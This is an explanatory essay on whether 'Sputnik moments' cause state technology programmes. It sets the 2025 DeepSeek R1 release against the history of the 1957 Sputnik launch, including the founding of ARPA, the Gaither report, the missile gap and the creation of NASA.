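# Sputnik and the 2025 DeepSeek "Sputnik moment" as triggers of state technology programmes

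## What a "Sputnik moment" is and how to tell whether a shock caused a programme

A Sputnik moment is an event that people see as proof that a rival has overtaken their country in a technology, and that spurs the country into action. The phrase refers to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. Sputnik 1 weighed 83 kilograms and did little more than send out radio beeps, but the rocket that launched it could also have carried a nuclear warhead to North America. Within a year the United States had set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for military research and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) for spaceflight, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided federal money for teaching science, mathematics and languages.

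In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a language model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best comparable American model on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had built it under US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Within a week the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most AI runs on, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

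The comparison matters because similar shocks appear in many race scenarios, which are written forecasts or stories in which competition between the United States and China drives the development of AI. In these scenarios, the shock prompts a government to start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. A national AGI project is one in which a government directs, owns or merges the leading efforts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes an American version in which the government races to develop advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. It takes this story from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company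 Anthropic, and notes that earlier accounts of such scenarios are often vague. The link between the shock and the project is one of the vague points, and Sputnik's launch in 1957 is the precedent that makes it sound natural.

### The phrase and its uses

The Russian word "sputnik" caught on in English at once. Minton's *Sputnik and Some of Its Offshootniks* records that some ten weeks after the launch, the lexicographer Clarence Barnhart announced an entry for it in his 1958 desk dictionary, defined as "An earth satellite". The political meaning came later, as speakers used 1957 as a story of alarm leading to reform. In 1983, a year with no notable move by a rival, Ronald Reagan compared the public debate over *A Nation at Risk*, a federal report on falling school standards, with the one after Sputnik, and asked the country to respond as well as it had in the 1950s. *The Sputnik Moment*,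 a column in The New York Sun's archive, describes such moments as periodic alarms about a foreign menace: the Soviets in the 1950s, the Germans and Japanese in the 1970s and 1980s, then the Chinese and the Indians.

Barack Obama's use of the phrase is the best documented. On 6 December 2010, at a community college in North Carolina, he told his audience that "our generation's Sputnik moment is back" (Obama administration, 2010). He was alarmed that China had the fastest trains and the fastest supercomputer in the world, and that the United States had slipped from first to ninth place in the share of young people with college degrees. He called for spending 3 percent of gross domestic product on research and development, while defending a three-year freeze on spending outside national security. He also treated a Sputnik moment as something the country's response would have to create, arguing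 that if this was truly going to be one, the country needed a commitment to innovation that it had not seen since Kennedy's challenge to go to the Moon.

Obama repeated the phrase in his State of the Union address of January 2011. In the passage reprinted in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) policy bulletin, he reminded Congress that he had called for space-race levels of research two years earlier, so the goal was older than the moment that was supposed to inspire it. He also proposed an equivalent of ARPA for education. According to *Do sputnik moments spur educational reform?*, an essay in The Conversation by a scholar of the rhetoric of school reform, neither a lasting debate nor the agency followed.

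In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a hypersonic missile that circled the globe before speeding towards its target. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Bloomberg Television that he did not know whether it was quite a Sputnik moment, "but I think it's very close to that". *China tests hypersonic weapon, US JCS chairman confirms* (Dominguez and Cazalet) also quotes him as saying that he had seen the term in the newspapers. China maintained that it had tested a reusable space vehicle, according to the Associated Press report *Gen. Milley calls Chinese weapon test ‘very concerning’* (Burns, 2021). Weapons experts who spoke to Axios for *Top general* (2021) rejected the comparison because the United States had developed similar technology for the Space Shuttle in the 1970s. One of them, Joshua Pollack of the Middlebury Institute,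 pointed out that in 1957 the Soviets had the technology first. Two months later the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that officials kept calling for a new Sputnik moment but that no single transformative one had occurred (CNAS, 2021).

People who declare a Sputnik moment claim that a rival is ahead in technology and that the country will now act, as if the second claim followed from the first. Even in 1957, it was doubtful that the Soviet Union was ahead. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recounts that the CIA had estimated as early as 1955 that a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957, and that American work on a satellite was level with the Soviet effort. The commentary would keep the phrase for cases in which the United States is ahead but conceals it, or in which a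 sensational story makes the public overreact and so opens the way to useful laws and spending.

"Shock" is a safer term than "Sputnik moment". It means a sudden public event that changes how leaders judge their country's technological position, whether or not the new judgement is correct or anybody acts on it. An event can shock Congress but not the president.

### Degrees of state mobilization

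State mobilization means a government commits new money, institutions or legal authority to a technology. These are very different commitments, and an argument from Sputnik to a national AGI project goes wrong if it treats them as the same.

The mildest response is for a government to change the rules. It restricts exports, requires licences or security standards, or lifts a regulation that slows companies down. Rules can be made quickly and cost the government little, and companies still decide what to build. A stronger response is to spend money through research grants, tax credits, purchases or subsidies. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 helps companies build chip factories in the United States. Companies still choose their own projects within the terms of the funding.

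A new agency is a further step, since it has its own staff, budget and legal powers and tends to outlive its founders. An agency need not have a single goal. ARPA, for example, paid outside researchers to pursue many lines of work at once. Only a directed project, the last step, puts the leading work under one chain of command for one stated purpose, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb and Apollo did for the Moon landing. A national AGI project would be a directed project, and a country could take every earlier step without starting one.

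A programme's budget is a poor measure of how far the state directs research. An education act can spread billions over thousands of colleges without directing anyone's research, while an order that costs almost nothing can put a laboratory under military command. It also matters who controlled the work before the shock. In 1957 the leading American satellite programmes already belonged to the Army and the Navy, so Washington could reorganize the work by moving its own people and contracts. In the 2020s, frontier labs, the private companies that build the most capable models, do the leading AI work. To direct that work, the US government would have to buy out, compel or persuade those companies.

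A government may also move up this scale without a shock. Barnett and Scher describe a "Light-Touch" world in which private companies lead and governments intervene little. This world is close to the present one, but they doubt it can last because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. If they are right, this steady pressure could lead to a national project without any Sputnik moment, and people would wrongly credit a shock that happened to come shortly before it.

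### How political scientists explain policy after a shock

Governments can attend to only a few of the problems they face. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution report, Signé (2026) starts from this limit and examines why some policies reach the agenda but never pass. A shock plainly helps a problem get attention, but it is harder to say whether it helps a policy get adopted. Political scientists have given three relevant answers.

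John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s, set out the best-known model of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as three largely separate streams. The first is problems that people want solved. The second is proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups develop over years, often before anyone is ready to adopt them. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often brief chance to join the three. A new problem can open one, and so can a change of government or national mood. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists windows as closing when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave or no single alternative emerges.

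For a technological shock, Kingdon's scheme predicts that the event supplies the problem and that what passes is a proposal somebody had already written, because attention moves on before anyone can design a large programme from nothing. The shock should therefore explain the date of a law far better than its contents, and it should lead to nothing where no proposal is ready or the politics do not fit. Obama's agency for education is probably an example of poor political fit, since he had a proposal and a slogan but Republicans had just taken the House of Representatives. The weakness of the scheme is that windows are much easier to spot afterwards. If we judge whether a window was open by whether the bill passed, the window cannot explain the result, so the scheme needs evidence from before the event.

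Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examines which events open policy windows. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw the attention of citizens and officials to a problem. In Birkland's reading, the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and its politics were already polarized. Much of what happens between an event and a policy change depends on organized groups. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) finds that most such events change the leading issues in their field, and that groups then often try to expand or contain the issue.

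That contest was evident in 1957, when Eisenhower called the satellite "one small ball in the air" and critics of American schools, such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, seized on the launch, according to The Conversation. The rest of the theory fits less well, because Sputnik and R1 did no physical damage and harmed only standing and expectations about the future. Birkland's contrast between visible and intangible damage implies that technological shocks should be weak focusing events, so the burst of legislation in 1958 looks more like an exception than a pattern to expect again.

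The third answer looks at conditions rather than events. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that new technology always creates losers at home, such as firms, workers and regions that depend on older technology, and that they resist public support for it. Governments override them when military or economic threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, a condition Taylor calls "creative insecurity". His theory predicts that support will last where the threat persists and domestic quarrels are comparatively mild, and that it will fade if the threat turns out to be small or the fight over who pays outweighs fear of the rival. However, Taylor wants to explain why some nations innovate more than others over decades, so his theory cannot settle why a particular agency appeared in a particular year. It is most useful for explaining why one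 programme survived and another did not.

### Four tests

A programme can follow a shock without being caused by it. Four questions help to tell whether the shock was the cause: was the programme already under way before the shock, did it bring new money or authority, did the state direct the leading work towards one goal, and did the programme last?

In a hypothetical country, government spending on computer research has been growing by 20 percent a year. At the end of year 3, a rival unveils a faster machine, newspapers talk of a Sputnik moment, and the minister announces a historic response.

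| Year | Actual spending (millions) | Spending had 20 percent growth continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 144 | 144 |
| 4 | 190 | 173 |
| 5 | 215 | 207 |
| 6 | 230 | 249 |

The minister attributes the whole rise of 46 million in year 4 to the shock, but the old rate of growth would have produced 29 million of it, so the shock can account for only 17 million. Spending is 8 million above the old trend in year 5 and 19 million below it in year 6. The programme was therefore largely under way already, and the shock brought some new money but no lasting gain. The ministry gave the extra funds to forty universities, while the companies that built the country's best machines carried on with their own plans. This is mobilization through funding, well short of a directed project.

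The trend line is itself a guess, though. If a finance ministry paper from year 2 showed a plan to hold spending at 150 million from year 4 onwards, the shock would account for 40 million in year 4 and 80 million in year 6. The effect would then have grown, reversing the earlier conclusion. Draft budgets, bills and internal plans from before the event are therefore better evidence than any speech after it, and where they do not survive, the answer has to remain uncertain.

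The same test applies to authority. Suppose the invented parliament also founds a computing agency in year 4, from a bill that had been in committee since year 2. The agency's design was already under way, and the shock led parliament to pass it, as Kingdon's account predicts. The shock still had an effect, but a smaller one than if it had led parliament to invent the agency.

The spending figures for American cases are obligations, the sums an agency commits to spend in a fiscal year. Grouping them by fiscal year can obscure whether an increase came after a shock. Fiscal year 1958 began on 1 July 1957, three months before Sputnik's launch, so part of that year's increase reflects decisions that Congress and the White House had already made. DeepSeek's R1 likewise arrived almost four months into fiscal year 2025.

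The question about direction is the strictest, because the state must direct the leading work to meet it. A government laboratory with a modest model of its own would not be enough while private companies stayed ahead and chose their own aims. The race scenarios also depend on this question, because governments could introduce rules, grants and even new agencies without ever starting a national AGI project. Answering the question about duration requires time more than documents. Historians can follow the programmes of 1958 over more than six decades, but the responses to R1 were less than two years old in October 2026, so any answer about how long they will last is provisional.

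## How Americans and Washington reacted to Sputnik in 1957

Sputnik was the second Soviet rocket success of 1957. According to *Why Gambit and Hexagon?*, a history of American spy satellites, the Soviet Union fired the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, from Kazakhstan on 21 August, and its dummy warhead landed in the Pacific some 6,400 kilometres away. Moscow announced the test later that month. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later complained that some American statesmen had not believed it. Six weeks after the test, the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit, and anyone with a suitable radio receiver could confirm that it was there.

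### From the launch to the new year

The news reached Americans on the evening of Friday, 4 October. Newspapers were full of Little Rock, Arkansas, where President Dwight Eisenhower had sent troops to enforce the desegregation of a high school. According to NASA's history of its own origins, the furor over the satellite took several days to build. Eisenhower was at his farm in Gettysburg, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (Cornell University Press, 2024). His press secretary told reporters that the United States had never thought of its satellite programme as a race, and the president's statement the next day mentioned only scientific interest. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri and former secretary of the Air Force, called the launch further proof of Communist superiority in missiles and blamed the administration's thrift. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority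 leader, heard the news at his Texas ranch. One of his aides recalled that he began planning a public inquiry that night.

On 9 October Eisenhower faced 245 reporters. The answer they quoted most was that the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota" (*The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower, 1957). In the next sentence he conceded that it proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, "and that is important". A day later, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), he told the council that anyone called to testify should stand firmly by the existing satellite programme. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, asked whether the country should plan to win the next breakthrough, perhaps a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not set up a vast programme in fields it knew nothing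 about and then try to outdo the Russians in each of them.

The Soviets launched Sputnik II on 3 November. It was six times as heavy as the first and carried a dog, Laika. On 7 November Eisenhower addressed the country from the Oval Office, listing American weapons and admitting that the Soviets were quite likely ahead in satellites. He announced that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would be his science adviser, and that a director in the Pentagon would oversee the missile projects of every service. In Oklahoma City a week later he promised that Americans would "not sacrifice security to worship a balanced budget", but he also defended balanced budgets in the same speech. On 25 November he suffered a mild stroke, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened his hearings on satellites and missiles the same day.

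The worst moment came on 6 December, when the Navy's new satellite rocket, Vanguard, rose about four feet and exploded as television cameras recorded it. Its schedule called for a dozen test flights, with no full attempt at orbit until the seventh. *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (*American Heritage*) recounts that, after two Sputniks, the press treated the first flight with a satellite on board as America's answer. Headline writers called it "Flopnik" and "Dudnik". On 7 January 1958, Lyndon Johnson told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would have total control over the earth. Two days later, Eisenhower began his State of the Union message (Eisenhower Library, 1958) by acknowledging that many Americans were troubled. An Army rocket launched the first American satellite, Explorer, at the end of the month.

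### Why a satellite looked like a missile

A rocket must bring its load to about 18,000 miles an hour to put it in orbit. A warhead needs somewhat less speed to reach another continent, so a rocket that can orbit a given weight can also send that weight across an ocean. Sputnik II implied a thrust of at least 500,000 pounds, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles. Khrushchev made this connection in a *New York Times* interview and argued that the Americans had no ICBM, because otherwise they would have launched a satellite themselves. Many Americans accepted both claims. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

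Khrushchev's first inference was partly right, since the R-7 was a missile that could cross an ocean. But a weapon also needs a warhead that fits in its nose, a casing that survives the heat of re-entry and guidance accurate enough to hit a target, and Sputnik tested none of these. Soviet warheads were still too large for the nose cone, and Soviet guidance lagged behind American work. The rocket's size was partly a sign of weakness, because the United States had better electronics, could build lighter warheads and so had less need of a giant rocket, as NASA historian Erik Conway explains in *Scientific American*'s *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007). Even Symington, while demanding immediate steps, told a news conference on 13 October that Russia had no operational ICBM yet, according to the Associated Press report in The Harvard Crimson, *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions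 On Missiles, Satellite Progress* (1957).

The second inference was wrong, because the lack of an American satellite was little evidence about American missiles. The Soviets had combined their satellite and missile programmes, but the Eisenhower administration had deliberately kept its own separate. It gave the satellite to the Navy, to be launched on a new rocket, so that the project would look scientific and would not delay the missiles. Newspaper readers could easily understand that a rival had a satellite in orbit, but they could not see the flaw in the inference unless they knew how the Pentagon had divided its rocket work.

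### Was there a panic?

Polls showed a more mixed reaction to Sputnik than the national shock that accounts of 1957 often describe. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of a seminar held a year after the launch, includes a report by Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, on polls from several organizations. In the Opinion Research Corporation's poll, 13 percent of respondents believed the country had fallen dangerously behind Russia, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent said it was at least level with Russia.

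In a Gallup poll in Washington and Chicago, 60 percent expected the Americans to make the next great advance. In Minnesota 65 percent thought the United States could launch its own satellite within thirty days, which was far too optimistic. In Baltimore only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many articles published after the launch hardly changed that. When asked how the Russians had managed it, 54 percent there had no idea and 25 percent said that the Russians tried harder. Michael concluded that any trauma occurred in Washington and not among the general public.

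Several of these samples covered only one city or state, so they may not represent the whole country. Half of the people Gallup interviewed in Washington and Chicago saw a blow to American prestige, which Michael's phrase "only 50 percent" plays down. Samuel Lubell, who talked to people in New Jersey, thought their unconcern hid misgivings.

The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the vast majority of Americans did not panic and that "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, created the crisis. Some of them believed in it, and others saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. For example, *Newsweek*'s editors scrapped more than 1.3 million copies of a cover about new cars to make room for Sputnik and an article on "Why We Are Lagging". Meanwhile, one of the magazine's own reporters was describing "massive" public indifference in Boston, according to Begley (2007) in *The Real Sputnik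 Story*.

*American Heritage* argues instead that the alarm persuaded readers, also citing polls. Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-range rockets. By early 1958 more than a third thought that Soviet rockets could wipe out most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s.

The two sets of figures conflict less than the two stories do. If 13 percent thought the country dangerously behind and 36 percent thought it behind for now, then 49 percent thought it behind, which is close to Gallup's half. People could believe that the Soviets had better rockets and still expect their own side to win. The fear of destroyed cities is harder to dismiss, but by the time Gallup measured it, Americans had also lived through Sputnik II, the Vanguard explosion and months of speeches about Soviet missiles. Without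 a comparable poll from before October 1957, nobody can tell how much of that fear the first satellite caused. I think the unease was real and grew over the winter, and that much of it probably came from the people who claimed to be reporting it.

The dispute affects how to judge Eisenhower. Robert Divine argues in *The Sputnik Challenge* that time has shown Eisenhower was wise to refuse hasty or extreme measures, but that he failed a crucial test of leadership by not convincing Americans that all was well. If Mieczkowski is right, most Americans needed little convincing, and the people Eisenhower failed to persuade were senators, editors and scientists. Approval ratings do not settle the matter, because Little Rock and a weakening economy also hurt him. His rating fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November according to the Cornell University Press history, or to 50 percent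 by late 1957 according to *American Heritage*. The pollster Claude Robinson concluded at the time that Eisenhower's popularity had dropped in the summer and that Sputnik had not lowered it further.

### What Eisenhower knew and what he could say

Eisenhower stayed calm partly because he had secret intelligence. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, CIA pilots began flying the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, and its photographs led him to believe that the Soviets were still testing their ICBM and had made no preparations to deploy it. CIA director Allen Dulles advised him to tell the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from a great height. Eisenhower refused because this would have endangered the flights and meant admitting that they violated Soviet airspace. The Soviets already knew about the flights but could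 not yet shoot the planes down, so the secrecy mostly kept the American public from learning about them.

The photographs proved less than later accounts suggest. A U-2 first photographed the R-7's launch site on 5 August 1957, and analysts were still studying the pictures when the missile flew. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, write that the intelligence agencies gave Eisenhower no clear picture of how many missiles the Soviets were building or how widely they were deploying them. Even a photograph showing that a place had no launch site in 1957 could not show how many sites the Soviets would have in 1960. Eisenhower saw this difference between present and future capability, and remarked at a meeting on 29 October that it would be interesting to see how soon the Soviets could get from a first test to a true operational capability, according to his aide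 Andrew Goodpaster's notes, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

Eisenhower also knew that the Army could have beaten the Soviets into orbit. On 20 September 1956 an Army team under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun had fired a rocket to a height of 682 miles, with sand in place of fuel in its last stage so that it could not reach orbit by accident. On 8 October 1957 the deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Army's Redstone could have orbited a satellite "a year or more ago". In his written *Statement by the President* (Eisenhower, 1957) of 9 October, Eisenhower publicly acknowledged that merging the satellite with military programmes could have put one into orbit already, though to the detriment of science and the missiles. He did not mention the Army or the year's delay in the statement, and at the press conference he played down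 the other services' claims.

Quarles saw an advantage in coming second. The Air Force was working on a reconnaissance satellite that would have to pass over Soviet territory, and no government had protested when Sputnik passed over its own. Begley writes that Eisenhower and his advisers welcomed Sputnik. That is true of the legal precedent, but the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, called the first foreign reactions "pretty somber", according to the council's minutes of 10 October.

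### The Gaither report and the missile gap

Work on the most alarming document of the crisis began before the launch. In April 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts to study a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. The Gaither panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, went well beyond shelters and reported on the whole nuclear balance. It presented its findings to the National Security Council on 7 November, the day of Eisenhower's television address.

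The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable. It wanted to disperse and shelter the bombers, increase the first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and increase medium-range missiles from 60 to 240. These measures would cost an extra 3 to 5 billion dollars a year for five years, not counting the shelters. According to *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Eisenhower asked whether the panel meant to bring back controls on the economy. He said a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but his government could not. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, objected that the United States would lose its European allies if it built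 shelters that they could not afford.

Eisenhower closed the meeting by wondering aloud how long its business would stay secret. Within about six weeks, in December, *The Washington Post* published a summary that portrayed the country as in the gravest danger in its history.

The defence budget rose by about 2 billion dollars in response to Sputnik, the Gaither report and the Democrats' attacks. That was between two-fifths and two-thirds of what the Gaither panel had wanted each year, and about 5 percent of a defence programme with a 38 billion dollar ceiling. Eisenhower reminded the council that Congress had cut his request for 39.5 billion dollars earlier in 1957, so part of the increase may only have restored that money. Missile spending had also already been rising steeply, from 3 million dollars in 1953 to 1.4 billion in 1957.

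The fear behind the Gaither report lasted much longer than the news about the satellite. Politicians called it the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviets were building ICBMs sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, traces the controversy to an intelligence estimate of 10 December 1957, which described the Soviet ICBM programme as an extremely high priority and perhaps a crash effort. Two years later a panel of missile experts found that the Soviets had carried out far fewer test flights than it had expected and called their pace "deliberate". The forecasts were still far too high. The table compares the launcher numbers in the main estimate, which the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, with the actual numbers that analysts later worked out.

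| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

When the agencies approved these figures, analysts had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites. They based their estimates on what one or two factories could produce, and they did not know that Moscow had decided to deploy few of its first missiles. The Air Force, which would operate many of the weapons built in response, gave the highest figures for the later years. In late 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence showed that the United States was ahead in missiles.

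### How the alarm reached the government

Michael divided Americans into policymakers, "issue-makers" in the press and other positions of authority, and the public at large. In his account, the first two groups assumed that the public was much more aroused than it was. Washington judged public interest by the amount of newspaper coverage, then said and did things that added to the confusion. For example, according to the minutes of 7 November, Eisenhower told the council he had received information that day that fear "had pervaded the population". The polls that Michael collected do not support this claim.

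Another speaker at the seminar, the social psychologist Raymond Bauer, described a similar error in the tariff debates of the time. About 90 percent of the letters Congress received favoured protection, while a majority in polls supported the law that allowed lower tariffs. Politicians hear from people who take the trouble to write, and in autumn 1957 the people most vocal about Sputnik often had something to gain.

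Johnson and Symington were likely candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. Symington wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate, but Johnson steered the inquiry to a subcommittee that he chaired. There he could appear bipartisan while Symington blamed Eisenhower and Republicans blamed Harry Truman, Eisenhower's Democratic predecessor. *Time* noted that Johnson had been "trumpeting economy" only that summer. Von Braun told the incoming defence secretary on the night of the launch that the Army could put up a satellite in sixty days, and a month later his team had permission to try. Scientists told *The New York Times* that the country had lost the lead because of a shortage of money.

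Eisenhower used the alarm too. On 15 October he told his science advisers that people were "alarmed and thinking about science" and that this might be put to good use. One of the advisers, the physicist Isidor Rabi, suggested that the president appoint a science adviser, and within a month Killian had the post. But Eisenhower had less to gain from the alarm than his critics, because he could not run again in 1960, and more reason to doubt it, because he had seen the U-2 photographs. In October, *Time*'s *The Race to Come* reported that the administration planned neither a "dollars-be-damned" crash programme in missiles nor a single effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Army, Navy and Air Force kept their separate missile programmes.

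## ARPA, NASA, the education act and the science budget after Sputnik

The services kept their missiles, but in the same weeks the new defence secretary, Neil McElroy, set out to keep the next generation of weapons out of their control. McElroy came from Procter & Gamble and took office on 9 October 1957, five days after the launch. His plan became ARPA. ARPA, the science adviser, NASA and the education act all grew out of proposals or organizations older than Sputnik, though some owed much more to the launch than others.

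### ARPA

McElroy asked the services how the Pentagon should organize its work in space. The Army and the Air Force each claimed all of it, and Army officers called the Moon "the high ground" that they ought to take. The Navy had no hope of winning all the work, so it proposed a joint body of the three services. Nobody had decided which service would operate future weapons, and each hoped to keep any it developed.

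Charles Thomas, president of the chemical company Monsanto, and the nuclear physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested to McElroy a new Manhattan Project for space, which he rejected as infeasible in peacetime. Their talks produced a more modest plan for an agency that would fund advanced research and report directly to the secretary. McElroy had set up a small research group of that kind at Procter & Gamble, which may be why he liked the plan. Thomas later said he did not know whether he and Lawrence had been the first to suggest it.

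A House subcommittee had recommended something similar in 1954. It thought the services neglected research that had no immediate military use, and it wanted the secretary of defence to fund such work from his own office. The recommendation had still not been carried out when Sputnik was launched.

McElroy told Congress on 20 November 1957 that he planned a "Special Projects Agency" to run satellite research and possibly missile defence, and later to develop whatever "vast weapon systems of the future" the secretary assigned to it. The armed services objected at once. They wanted to confine the agency to satellites and missile defence, and they struck the words "manage" and "operate" from its draft charter because they thought no other part of the Pentagon was entitled to operate anything. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refused in writing to concur. In December, while McElroy was in Europe, the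 Air Force created its own Directorate of Astronautics for its satellite and missile defence work, and McElroy had to make it back down. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the Air Force's missile programme, told senators that the new agency would be "a very great mistake".

McElroy prevailed because Eisenhower supported him. The president had complained about rivalry between the services since long before Sputnik, and in his January State of the Union message he announced that a single organization would take over the Pentagon's satellite and missile defence technology. He also asked Congress for 10 million dollars to start it. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, questioned whether a secretary could create an operating agency without a new law, and the argument took several more weeks. McElroy issued the founding directive on 7 February 1958, according to *The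 Sputnik surprise*, an account by the agency, which is now called DARPA.

On paper ARPA was powerful, with charge of every American space programme and of advanced research on missile defence, and a budget of about 520 million dollars for fiscal 1959. Part of that money came from programmes the services were already running, so the figure overstates what Sputnik added. ARPA built no laboratories and mostly worked through the services' contracting offices, which was a lasting concession to them. By June 1959 it had only about seventy professional staff.

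Sputnik's contribution is clearest in the fight over ARPA's charter. The complaint about duplicated research and the proposal to give the secretary of defense his own research money were both years old, but earlier secretaries had been unable to impose an agency like ARPA on the military services. Sputnik gave McElroy a reason to try and made the public willing to listen to Eisenhower.

### A scientist in the White House

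The creation of a science adviser met far less resistance, partly because it took nothing away from anyone. Scientists already advised the government through a committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned how the economy would supply a war. Isidor Rabi suggested an adviser when the committee met Eisenhower on 15 October 1957, a meeting scheduled before Sputnik. An official who attended recalled the president saying that he had felt the need for such help "time and again".

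Not all scientists wanted a change of course. On 8 October Eisenhower had consulted Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Cornell University Press, Bronk told the White House that the Soviet achievement gave no reason to alter American research, and that the country could not keep changing its programme in response to the Russians.

James Killian, who got the job, had already called publicly for changes. In June 1956 he told a Senate inquiry into air power that the Soviet Union was training more scientists and engineers than the United States and turning ideas into weapons faster. He wanted more basic research, more scientists in training and a Pentagon that dealt with new weapons as whole systems. His arguments had not changed when Eisenhower took up much of this programme after the launch.

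Eisenhower moved the old committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. Neither Killian nor the committee had a research budget or authority over any laboratory. Killian attended cabinet and National Security Council meetings, and his influence depended on the president's trust. In January 1958 he recommended that the Navy's Vanguard project go ahead with its scheduled launches but grow no further, and that any extra resources go to the Army's rocket team. Two months later he settled the form of the civilian space agency.

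After Sputnik, scientists gained direct access to the president, but that access depended on his trust. Richard Nixon abolished the science adviser's post and the advisory committee in 1973, and Congress created a new White House science office three years later.

### Why NASA was civilian and how ARPA lost its space work

In early 1958 members of Congress had several plans for space. Two Democratic senators, Albert Gore and Clinton Anderson, wanted to give the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. Hubert Humphrey and Estes Kefauver, also Democrats, proposed a Department of Science and Technology. Lyndon Johnson created a Senate committee on outer space and chaired it himself. The White House risked losing control of space policy.

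Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run the space programme, although he often gets the credit for insisting on a civilian agency. On 4 February he told Republican leaders in Congress that space should stay with the department because the main American interest for some years would be military. He was thinking of reconnaissance satellites. When Senator William Knowland argued for sending a probe to the Moon, Eisenhower replied that he would rather have a good Redstone, the Army's missile, and that he did not think the country had an enemy there.

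Killian heard this exchange and disagreed. Eisenhower asked the science committee for a recommendation that same day. The committee judged that the Atomic Energy Commission's main work was too far removed from space, and it knew that Eisenhower was unlikely to accept a new department. That left the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal body that had studied flight since 1915. Its director, Hugh Dryden, had already published a plan in January for a civilian space research programme led by an expanded NACA.

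NACA suited the committee because it was civilian but had worked with the armed forces for decades, which eased fears of a feud with the Pentagon. A civilian agency also fitted the policy of keeping Vanguard separate from the missiles. Secret work could stay in the Pentagon, and the reconnaissance satellite Eisenhower cared about could remain under military and intelligence control, so he gave up less than his February remarks suggest.

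Killian recommended the plan on 5 March. Eisenhower still worried that the new agency and ARPA would pay for the same things, and Killian answered that both would have to bring their proposals to him. The bill went to Congress on 2 April. Johnson insisted on adding a National Aeronautics and Space Council to advise the president, which Eisenhower did not want. The two met on 7 July to settle the matter, and Eisenhower gave way to speed up the bill. Both houses passed the final version unanimously, and he signed it on 29 July.

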